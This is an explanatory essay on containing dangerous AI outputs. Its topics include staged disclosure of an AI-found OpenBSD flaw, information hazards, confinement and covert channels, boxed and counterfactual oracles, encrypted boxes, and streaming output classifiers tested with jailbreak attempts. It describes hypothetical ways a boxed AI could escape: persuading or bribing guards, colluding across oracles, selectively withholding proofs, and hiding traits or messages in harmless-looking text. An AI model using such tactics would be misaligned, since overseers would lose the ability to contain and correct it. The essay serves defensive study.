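# Containing dangerous AI outputs: piecemeal inspection, quarantine, sandboxes and staged release

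## What makes an AI output dangerous?

An AI output is dangerous if it could cause serious harm when someone reads, runs or builds it. The usual examples are working software exploits (code or data that turns a flaw in a program into an attack) and designs for toxic molecules. Containing such an output means keeping it away from people who could misuse it and machines it could damage. Most AI outputs are harmless, so an organisation has to inspect them to find the ones it should contain, and the inspection carries its own risks.

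### One flaw, from discovery to publication

In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

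*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the search worked. Mythos Preview ran as an agent, an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running code, as well as writing text. It worked in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to stop a program or agent from affecting anything outside it. This sandbox was a container that held OpenBSD and its source code and had no connection to the internet or other systems. (An air gap is stricter because it physically separates a computer from every outside network.) The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the software to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration exploit and steps to reproduce it. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

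Inspection came next. A second Mythos Preview agent received each report with the question whether the bug was real and interesting, and professional human validators then checked the most severe ones before Anthropic contacted anybody. These inspectors were free to read whole reports. A more cautious inspector might use partial decoding, which here means reading only part of an output, or reducing it to a simpler form, before deciding whether to open the rest. (The phrase has no settled technical meaning.)

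Until a security flaw is fixed, a report describing it is a set of instructions for an attack, and somebody has to store it. Quarantine means holding an output where few people and no connected machines can reach it until someone has judged it. For flaws still unfixed in April, Carlini and colleagues claimed their findings without revealing them by publishing a hash commitment, a digital fingerprint of a secret document that later proves the document existed and what it said.

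Somebody also has to study the flaw to learn how bad it is, and opinions differed. Carlini and colleagues called it the most critical vulnerability they had found in OpenBSD. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, a report for the German technology site heise, called it impressive but asked whether the bug was as dramatic as Anthropic had presented it, since it forces a restart and has probably never caused a crash in practice.

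Coordinated disclosure means first telling the people who can fix a flaw, then telling the public after a fix or a set delay. Anthropic did this with a flaw in OpenBSD. OpenBSD (2026) issued its patch on 25 March, and the public description followed on 7 April. But the patch notice named the faulty part of the system and included the corrected code, so from 25 March anyone who had not installed the patch was running a machine with a publicly documented weakness.

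The model was released more slowly than the finding. Anthropic gave the model to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Restricted access like this lets only vetted people or organisations use a model or see an output. It can be the first step of a staged release, in which a model or finding becomes available to more people, or in more detail, at each step.

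### Four kinds of harm

The OpenBSD report could have done harm in the most familiar way, by reaching a reader who wanted to use it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a well-known case of the same kind in chemistry, in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, including known agents and new structures. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that nobody made or tested the molecules, so the demonstration showed how easily a drug-design tool can be repurposed, but not that the new structures are as poisonous as the model predicted.

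Turning such a list into a poison still takes laboratory work, and evidence from biology suggests that this step matters. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. By contrast, in a 2026 study of tasks done purely on a computer, novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis arguing that results like those of the first study understate the risk, because the hands-on barrier is lower than people assume. A working exploit needs no laboratory work, so it can be used as soon as the model produces it.

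Other outputs do their damage on the machine that opens them, whatever the reader intends. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to handle video. A specially built video file could use the flaw to crash the program decoding the file, so an inspector who played it to check it would trigger the flaw. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to turn into anything worse than a crash. But in another case, the model wrote a web browser exploit that broke out of both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's, so the usual precaution of opening a suspect file inside a sandbox is not always enough (a later section covers the sandbox failures of 2026).

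An output can also be dangerous because it persuades the person reading it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems argued against laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, and more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This matters for containment because the person who judges an output also has to read it, and could be persuaded by it. The results don't transfer directly, since a charity donor is easier to persuade than an inspector whose job is to be suspicious. Coached experts could tie with an AI that was limited to human typing speed and message length. This suggests that inspectors would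 be safer if they received only short, slow messages, though the experiments did not test that.

The last kind of harm comes from content that the inspector cannot see. People have long hidden secret messages in ordinary text, which is called linguistic steganography. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) count 148 methods for doing this and 60 countermeasures in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*. AI output can also pass on a trait without containing a message or anyone intending to hide one. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers, so a human inspector would find only numbers in the rest, and then train a "student" model on those replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says the cat.

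It is unclear how much of a threat this is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect fragile. It appeared when the researchers trained a small add-on to the student (LoRA, a common method that takes little compute) and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. In a version with wolves, at the add-on size where the effect was strongest, the student named the animal in 50.4% of answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training. This fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the instructions, compared with 8.9% with no training.

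*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), however, found that faithful paraphrases of ordinary text can also carry a preference. The student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it, so filtering by meaning would not have helped. The evidence is limited to a teacher and student built from the same model. The paper suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it, which are both different from inspecting the data.

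### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the older and broader form of this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes persuasive lies, although a lie written by an AI system can certainly be a hazardous output. His term is otherwise much wider, and covers even the risk of learning how a film ends.

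Some of Bostrom's subtypes fit the software case closely. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and a finished exploit is one too. An idea hazard needs no details, because a general idea or a demonstration that something is possible may be enough for a capable person. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something people could already have known. Carlini and colleagues created a small one when they announced an unpatched flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that cloud providers use to keep customers' workloads apart. They withheld the product's name and published only a hash of the details, but they still revealed the type of flaw and the type of product. An information system hazard is an input that makes a computer system behave badly, such as the FFmpeg video.

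Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the benefits of the information outweigh the harm. He warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to it, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Anyone who proposes to quarantine AI outputs has to answer these objections, especially when the vulnerability report that helps an attacker is also what a maintainer needs to write the fix.

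### Outputs, models and copies

Containing an output is a different task from containing the model that made it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, distinguishes between measures that change the model (removing dangerous knowledge, or training it to refuse), measures that detect dangerous inputs and outputs, and controls on who may use the model. A developer can succeed at one of these and fail at another. If the OpenBSD report had leaked, attackers would have had the flaw even if Anthropic had guarded Mythos Preview perfectly, and if they had obtained the model instead, they could have paid for their own thousand runs to look for it.

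The two also differ in whether a mistake can be undone. When a model runs on its developer's servers, every use passes through the developer, who can close an account at any time. The developer cannot withdraw access to a model with open weights, one whose parameters anyone can download. Access to a leaked output cannot be withdrawn either, because a digital copy is as good as the original, its holder need not tell anyone about it, and deleting the original does not affect the copy.

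Copies of a dangerous output can sometimes lose their value. For example, the OpenBSD exploit no longer works on a machine once the patch is installed, however many people have the file. The human body can't be patched in this way against a list of toxic molecules.

### Repeated exposure and stacked barriers

Since nobody can recall a copy, one failure is enough, and small risks add up. Suppose a store of hazardous outputs has a chance p of leaking in any one period. The chance that it gets through one period safely is 1 − p, and if the periods are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

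1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1% a year and n is 50 years, the chance of no leak is 0.605, so the chance of at least one is about 39%. To keep the 50-year risk to 1%, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 5,000.

The same formula applies when the risk is spread across organisations or outputs instead of years. If fifty organisations each hold a copy for one year, at 1% risk each, the combined risk is the same 39%. A filter that misses 1 in 10,000 hazardous outputs has about a 63% chance of missing at least one of the first 10,000 it sees. The formula assumes that p stays fixed, but p may well change, since staff may become more skilled and attackers may get better models.

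The natural response is to put barriers in series, so that an output escapes only if all of them fail. Suppose two barriers each fail 1 time in 100. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has. If the failures are independent, this is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. If whatever defeats the first barrier always defeats the second, the second adds no protection and the chance is still 1 in 100.

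Most real cases fall somewhere in between, and they tend to be worse than people expect. If a tenth of each barrier's failures are common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats several barriers or several organisations at once, both barriers fail together about 1 time in 925. That is roughly eleven times as often as if all the failures were independent.

The inspection of the OpenBSD report shows where such a fault could come from. The first check on Mythos Preview's findings was Mythos Preview, and whatever the model failed to notice while writing a report it may also fail to notice while reviewing it. The human validators are a more independent check. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, and were within one level in 98%. That is good evidence about the reports that reached them. It is much weaker evidence about serious flaws that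 the model had rated as minor, since only the reports it rated most severe went on to the humans. (The aim of this filter was to spare maintainers a flood of trivial reports, so a miss here meant a flaw left unfixed. In a filter built for containment, a miss would mean a release.)

The unpatched virtual machine monitor is a larger-scale example, because if many organisations build their sandboxes on the same product, a serious flaw in it weakens all of them at once. Mythos Preview failed to produce a working exploit in this case. The Frontier Model Forum advises testing protective measures both separately and together, since parts that work alone can still have weaknesses in combination.

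### Prevention or delay

Whether containment has worked depends on whether it was meant to keep the output in permanently or only long enough for someone to prepare a defence. The OpenBSD case succeeded as a delay, since a fix was available thirteen days before Anthropic described the flaw. Permanent containment doesn't apply as a standard there, because Anthropic always meant to publish.

Anthropic also aimed for delay when it limited the model's release. In its April announcement, it said that such capabilities would soon spread, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that the limited release was meant to let defenders start before similar models became widely available. By 6 October 2026 Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify under an expanded programme. Bostrom describes the same reasoning in military research, where a leading country accepts that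 its discoveries will leak and relies on staying a few steps ahead. He cautions that a larger lead may itself make secrets leak faster, in which case hurrying forward gains little.

Delaying publication is more likely to work than trying to keep something secret forever. If a secret has a constant 1% chance of leaking each year, it will almost certainly get out eventually. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow at most 135 days (90 plus 45) between reporting a flaw and publishing it. At the same rate, the chance of a leak in that time is about 0.4%.

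Delaying a leak of software vulnerabilities helps only if maintainers patch them in the meantime, and when Anthropic announced the project in April, over 99% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Somebody else can also find the same flaw independently, however well the first finder guards the file, and this becomes more likely as more people get models this capable. Delay helps much less for outputs with no patch in prospect, such as a design for a new poison, so the standard that matters for them is preventing a leak altogether.

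## Can an output be read safely one piece at a time?

When no patch is expected, an inspector would like to know what an output is before opening all of it. Decoding only part of it seems to make this possible, provided that decoding the first part is safe. Some of the clearest thinking about that comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), where researchers have asked how to handle a message from an unknown sender.

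### When reading means running

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, start with the easiest case, a picture. The SETI Decrypt Challenge, a practice message from 2017, consisted of 1,902,341 bits. That number is a product of primes, which suggests that the bits are the black and white pixels of an image. A reader who notices this can print the image and study it on paper. Paper doesn't execute anything, so printing removes the danger from viruses, but what the picture means to people could still do harm.

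More complex messages are harder to put on paper. TeX, the system that mathematicians use to typeset formulas, is a complete programming language, so a TeX file of equations is a program that a computer has to run to display the page. A sender would probably also compress a long message, and decompressing it would take billions of steps, too many for anyone to do by hand. In both cases the reader has to execute part of the message to find out whether it is safe to execute. The video file that crashes FFmpeg is a real example of this danger.

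Richard Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab, suggested in *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) that SETI signals might need decontamination, and he recommended analysing them on quarantined machines. He also warned, in a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), that a message can easily be so large that its underlying intent would not be apparent. The security specialist Marcus Leech replied in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis* that a sender who has never seen a terrestrial computer, and who gets no feedback from one, faces overwhelming odds against writing a virus that works on it.

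Leech's reply is a good one about aliens, but it doesn't apply to AI. Language models learn from human code, and Mythos Preview could run the software it was attacking and see what happened. The reply also misses the scenario that worries Hippke and Learned most, in which the sender doesn't need to exploit a flaw. They imagine a message that opens with a friendly note saying the galactic library is attached, as an AI that will learn the reader's language and answer questions. The message also gives instructions for running the AI.

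They then imagine quarantining this program on a computer on the Moon with remote-controlled fusion bombs beside it. They expect the quarantine to fail because of the people involved. The AI might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing capacity, or find a guard whose daughter is dying. Whistleblowers might tell the public, and a movement might form to free it. They argue that if the chance of escape in any period is above zero, the AI will eventually get out.

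That is the compounding risk from the previous section, and it grows only for as long as the box is in use. If the operators run the machine for a week and then destroy it, they face only a week's risk. Hippke and Learned's conclusion is also narrower than their title. They hold that nobody can decontaminate a complex message *with certainty*, which leaves a choice between destroying it and accepting some risk. A risk-averse reader would destroy it. They themselves judge the risk very small and the potential benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read an incoming message. (Cosmos' *Don't open ET communications, researchers say* covered the argument under a headline that reverses this advice.)

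Hippke and Learned advise humans who send messages into space to transmit no code, only text, images and music in simple formats. A radio astronomer can't make an alien sender follow that advice, but an AI developer can enforce it on a model by accepting only plain text up to a fixed length, discarding everything else and asking again. This removes most of the danger to the inspector's machine when the output is meant for people to read. It helps less when the output is a program, because a printout shows the code but not what it will do.

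### Sampling a large file

Plain text can still be too long to read. A gigabyte is about 170 million words, which would take a person nearly four years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. An inspector can only read a sample of a file that size.

Suppose 1% of the blocks in a large file are harmful, and the inspector reads 100 blocks chosen at random. Each block has a 99% chance of being harmless, so the chance of missing every harmful block is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That chance rises quickly as harmful blocks become rarer.

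| Share of blocks that are harmful | Chance that 100 random blocks miss them all | Blocks to read for a 1% chance of missing them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.003% | 44 |
| 1% | 37% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 46,050 |

If the file contains a single harmful block, an inspector who wants a 99% chance of finding it has to read 99% of the file.

These figures hold only if the inspector chooses blocks at random, so that whoever wrote the file can't predict which ones will go unchecked. The inspector must also be able to recognise a harmful block without seeing the rest of the file. In a compressed file every block looks like noise, and in an ordinary file the harm may come from how harmless pieces fit together (the next section covers this).

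Sampling also exposes the inspector to harmful blocks. Someone who reads 459 blocks from a file in which 1% are harmful will read four or five harmful ones on average. Sampling is acceptable for a list of candidate molecules, which doesn't affect the person reading it, but it is a poor way to inspect text that might persuade its reader or files that might attack the program displaying them.

### Limiting what can come out

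An organisation can restrict what a program is able to send instead of searching its finished output. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) gave the classic account of why this is hard. The confinement problem is how a customer can run somebody else's program on confidential data so that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that a leak, unlike a wrong result, generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

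He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, that the program writes to and someone else reads later. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, are meant to carry information to the owner, but the amount billed could encode a few extra bits. Covert channels were never intended to carry information, as when a program changes the load on a shared computer and another program observes the change.

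Lampson called total isolation, where the confined program may not call any other program, "quite impractical", because even innocuous-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that the customer decide everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and that the operating system enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. Where that is too burdensome, a customer willing to accept some leakage can limit how fast the covert channels carry information. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels reduces performance unreasonably.

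Even a tight limit on a covert channel's rate lets through a lot of information over time. At one bit a second, a channel carries 86,400 bits a day, or about 11 kilobytes.

Lampson's customer wanted the program's answer and feared everything else that might come out, but with a dangerous AI the answer itself is also a risk. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions, and found considerable challenges even in this narrow design. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, explain the main one. Even in a perfect box, where the AI can affect the world only through its answers, a capable enough system might find an answer that persuades people to let it out. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore assume that at least one such answer exists and that the system gains more from release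 than from anything else. Under these assumptions, a system that can choose its words freely will give that answer.

One of their two remedies is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that people have approved in advance. The most extreme version can say only yes or no. A choice from N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so an answer picked from a list of 20 carries at most about 4.3 bits. A thousand such answers carry up to about 4,300 bits, enough for 540 characters of ordinary text, or a long paragraph. Sending a picture the size of the SETI Decrypt Challenge would take about 440,000 answers. By comparison, a single 500-word chatbot reply has room for about 24,000 bits at eight bits a character, about the same as 5,500 answers from the list.

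These are upper limits on what a system could send if it chose every answer for its own purposes. Answering questions correctly removes most of that freedom, but the limits matter if the system is trying to send something other than correct answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest setting the limit by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and keeping every answer below it. Nobody knows that length, and a series of short answers could exceed it anyway. They therefore require that the system's reward depend only on its next answer, so that it gains nothing by spreading a plan over many answers. If they divide a question among several oracles, each oracle's part of the answer has to be checkable before they ask the next oracle. For example, a question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten bits. Two oracles could supply five each, but if nobody can check the first five until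 the second five arrive, the oracles could cooperate on a dangerous message that neither could send alone.

### Removing the reason to manipulate

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets the answers be as long as the user likes, and tries to make sure that the system has nothing to gain from influencing whoever reads them. They call it the counterfactual oracle. Before each question, a random event E, the "erasure", occurs with some small probability. If it occurs, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system waits to find out what really happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If it doesn't occur, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

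R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question (a share price in three months, say), o is the oracle's answer and S is a scoring rule. A common scoring rule is −(F − o)², under which the expected score after an erasure is

−Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)²

The oracle can't affect the first term, because nobody reads its answer after an erasure. The second term reaches its maximum of zero when o equals the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. So the oracle does best by answering honestly about the world in which its answer goes unread. An answer that persuaded people to release the oracle would get no reward, since people read answers only when the reward is zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result by tracing causes. The state of the actual world doesn't affect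 the system's reward, so the system has no incentive to influence that world. A variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) confines the erasures to the world model the system uses for planning.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When a prediction was published, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could have predicted 10.5 for that company and been exactly right, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The design is meant to prevent this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. The counterfactual oracle's error fell to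 zero when nobody read its answers but stayed above zero when people did. With the figures in this example, the remaining root-mean-square error works out at about 4.4.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can find the counterfactual answer. It provides little evidence about manipulation, because the network produced one number per company and had no way to manipulate anyone.

Whether the remaining error matters depends on the question. Someone who asks about a future disaster wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the answer, so that they can try to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes these as predictions that should prove self-negating. But an investor who wants next month's actual price gets the wrong number, because the prediction assumes that nobody acts on it.

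The design also limits what anyone can ask. The automated scorer has to be able to judge the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment without having seen the answer. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if 1% of questions lead to one, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions. Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs also assume that the system maximises exactly the reward its designers specified. Whether a trained model does that has to be tested empirically, because it can't be settled by the mathematics.

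### Running a program under encryption

In 2010 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a cryptographic box. It relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Schneier on Security's *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* explains that if you encrypt a number with an ordinary cipher, double the encrypted version and decrypt the result, you get gibberish. With a homomorphic scheme, operations on the encrypted version have predictable effects on the original number.

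In Christiano's proposal, an operator encrypts the suspect program and runs it on a machine kept well away from the secret key. Everything that the program writes stays encrypted. After a set time the operator destroys the program, and a checker, also running under encryption, tests whether the output meets a precise specification. The operator then decrypts a single bit, pass or fail. If the bit is "fail", the rest stays sealed. Christiano wanted the output to be a second AI that the checker could certify as safe. If it passed, the operator would run that AI under encryption as well and decrypt only what it had to say. (He accepted that certifying an AI in this way is probably extremely difficult.)

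The scheme deals with Lampson's covert channels in a single step. An observer who could tell from the machine's behaviour what the encrypted program was doing would have broken the encryption, which cryptographers have good reason to think is infeasible. This protection doesn't cover the machine that holds the secret key, which might leak the key through its physical emissions.

A more ordinary objection is that the known schemes were very inefficient, as Christiano acknowledged. Schneier warned readers in his post to separate the theoretical from the practical. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes work, begun in 2023, on such a box with encryption meant to stay secure against unlimited computing power. It reports that the schemes offering this security work only on quantum computers.

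Encryption also doesn't protect against a harmful output that passes the check. In a follow-up essay, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano considered asking a hostile AI for a mathematical proof. A filter can confirm that the proof is valid, but a theorem has many valid proofs, and the AI might choose one that also encodes a threat or a trick. So his filter would release only one bit, indicating whether the AI had found a proof, and would always release it after exactly ten minutes so that the timing carried no information.

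He then tried to recover the whole proof from such bits by putting each question to a fresh AI. The first questions are whether there is a proof one symbol long, then two symbols long, and so on. Once the length is known, the next questions are whether there is a proof of that length starting with 0, then with 00, and so on. This yields the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so the AI cannot choose which proof it is. The method takes about two questions per bit. A more elaborate version needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long, because it adds constraints until only one proof satisfies them all and then releases that proof in full.

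To keep a channel narrow, an inspector needs to limit how much choice the sender has, rather than the length of the message. If the filter will accept only one proof, its author can't use it to say anything else, even if the proof is a trillion symbols long. A one-word answer chosen from a list of 20 lets its author convey up to 4.3 bits.

Christiano later added a note saying that this scheme "doesn't work at all". The filter can verify a "yes", because the AI has to supply a proof, but it can't verify a "no", so AIs could steer the search towards a proof that suited them by selectively withholding others. Christiano had relied on the threat of punishment to prevent this. His readers doubted that the threat would work on an AI that expected to gain enough from a later escape, or that was willing to cooperate with its successors. The objection has less force for problems with exactly one right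 answer, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, because the system can refuse to answer but can't choose among answers. Even then, the right answer can do harm, since factoring a number from somebody's encryption key breaks the key.

### When the correct answer does the harm

The number of bits in an output limits how many different messages the sender can choose from, but it doesn't measure the consequences of the message chosen. Twenty-four yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one line in a program of 16 million lines. If that line contains an unpatched flaw, the answers are extremely useful to the maintainers and equally useful to an attacker. An answer naming the most poisonous of 20 candidate molecules carries only 4.3 bits, and a better-built box would not change what it reveals.

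Sometimes an output is dangerous because the question left something out. Hippke and Learned imagine a cure for cancer that arrives as blueprints for tiny robots that nobody understands, and ask whether people should build and release them. In an essay, Christiano worries that almost any cancer cure might also wipe out humanity. If so, a filter that checks only for "cures cancer" would let a lethal cure through even if the AI had no influence over which cure came out. People can reduce this risk by specifying the question better and testing the answer on a small scale before relying on it.

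In other cases the question is complete and the answer is right, but the person asking wants to hurt someone. No limit on the channel helps then, because the person asked for the harmful answer. Protection has to come from controlling who may ask or which questions the system will take.

Narrowing the channel also makes an oracle less useful. An oracle with a list can choose among 20 drugs that people have already thought of, but it can't suggest a new one. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an oracle picks the most promising research project from a list. The funder pays for that project and for another chosen at random, and rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The oracle's answer can still be valuable even though it is only a few bits long, but the funder has to pay for a second project to measure how valuable it was.

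This approach would have only partly suited the OpenBSD flaw. A short answer could have told the maintainers which part of the code to look at. But the explanation, the demonstration and the steps to reproduce the crash would have needed thousands of bits, and without them skilled people would have had to work out what was wrong. A narrow channel therefore works best when an answer is hard to find but quick to check. When most of the value is in the writing, the organisation loses most of what it wanted from the AI.

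### Does the halting problem rule out containment?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make the much stronger claim that the limits of computation make containing a superintelligence impossible in principle. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

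Suppose a procedure, Harm(R, D), always correctly decided whether running program R on input D would harm humans. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful. Running T on its own is harmless, so the new program causes harm exactly when T stops. We could therefore use Harm to decide whether T stops on I. No procedure can do that for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

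This result is sound, and it means that no scanner can take any AI-written program and always decide correctly whether it is harmful. But a practical containment system can avoid each of the conditions the proof needs.

The checker in the proof has to allow every harmless program as well as stop every harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as containable only if the control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". It is possible to build a checker that refuses every program it can't prove harmless within an hour. Such a checker will refuse many harmless programs, which makes it less useful but doesn't breach containment.

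Real computers are also finite. A closed machine with b bits of memory has at most 2^b states, so if it runs for more than 2^b steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, the halting question can therefore always be answered for such a machine, but with only 300 bits of memory this could take about 2 × 10^90 steps. The paper's example is the "busy beaver", a tiny program designed to write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The six-state record-holder at the time ran for more than 10^36,534 steps. Watching a program to see what it does can therefore be hopeless even where Turing's theorem doesn't apply. But an operator who stops every program after an hour doesn't need to know whether it would have stopped by itself.

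The proof also concerns arbitrary programs, but engineers can require simple ones. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program behaves as specified, works for highly restricted programs and is useful in safety-critical applications such as train scheduling. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, but accepts that a noughts-and-crosses program can be completely verified.

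Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restrictions of this kind are useless for a superintelligence, which would run general-purpose code and take the state of the world as its input. They argue that society would want it to work on epidemics and climate change, which don't fit into a restricted program. This objection is serious for a system that acts freely in the world, but it applies much less to one that can only choose from a list of approved answers, because the inspector can judge each answer without predicting what the program will do.

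They also concede that people who use smartphones every day have no proof that launching an app won't start a nuclear war, yet are confident for practical purposes that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may well be right, but their doubt depends on how capable and unpredictable such a system would be, and the theorem gives no further reason for it.

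For a finite system, the difficulty is the number of cases to check. If the system can give only 20 approved answers, an organisation can examine each one before switching the system on. But a series of 1,000 such answers can take about 10^1,301 different forms, too many to examine in advance, so somebody has to check the series while the system is producing it.

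## How are outputs checked while they are being written?

A chatbot's answers are too varied for anyone to approve in advance, so the developer has to judge each one as the model writes it. Because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a second program, called a classifier, can read the answer as it grows and stop it partway.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described an early version of Anthropic's system. An input classifier reads the user's request and can refuse it outright. If the request passes, the main model starts to answer, and after every token an output classifier estimates the probability that the *finished* answer will be harmful. Write t₁, …, t_k for the tokens so far and y = 1 for "the whole answer is harmful". The system stops the answer at the first k for which

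p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k) > threshold

To train the classifiers, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted topics (such as high-school chemistry) and forbidden ones (such as acquiring restricted chemicals). A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote requests and answers on each topic, and the researchers created more examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising these. The output classifier learned to predict a whole answer's label from the text up to any point in it. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new training data.

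When the system stops an answer partway, it can't take back what the user has already read. A developer could avoid this by holding each answer until the model had finished it, but users would have to wait, and Sharma and colleagues wanted text to keep appearing immediately. Checking during writing also means that a harmless answer has to stay under the threshold at every token, so a long answer has more chances to set off a false alarm.

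The software around the classifier has to work too. During testing, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. This made it seem that one person had beaten the system completely.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets round a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. The test used ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a success. In an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

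The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was useless as a product. An improved version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. The paid attackers did not test this version, so the evidence from human testing and the evidence of practicality come from different systems.

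### A cheaper check in two stages

The output classifier of 2025 read answers without the questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that it could miss harmful answers that look innocent without the request. Disguising answers did make them less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under another. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

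Their remedy was a single classifier that reads the question and the answer together. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, they added a lighter check that reads all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. An alarm from this first check doesn't refuse anybody, so the developer can make the check very sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a similar setup, where a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation is about biology.

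In the final design the cheap check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes internally as it writes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe of this kind takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word would not stop an answer. If the probe's running score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system decides on the combined score

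0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

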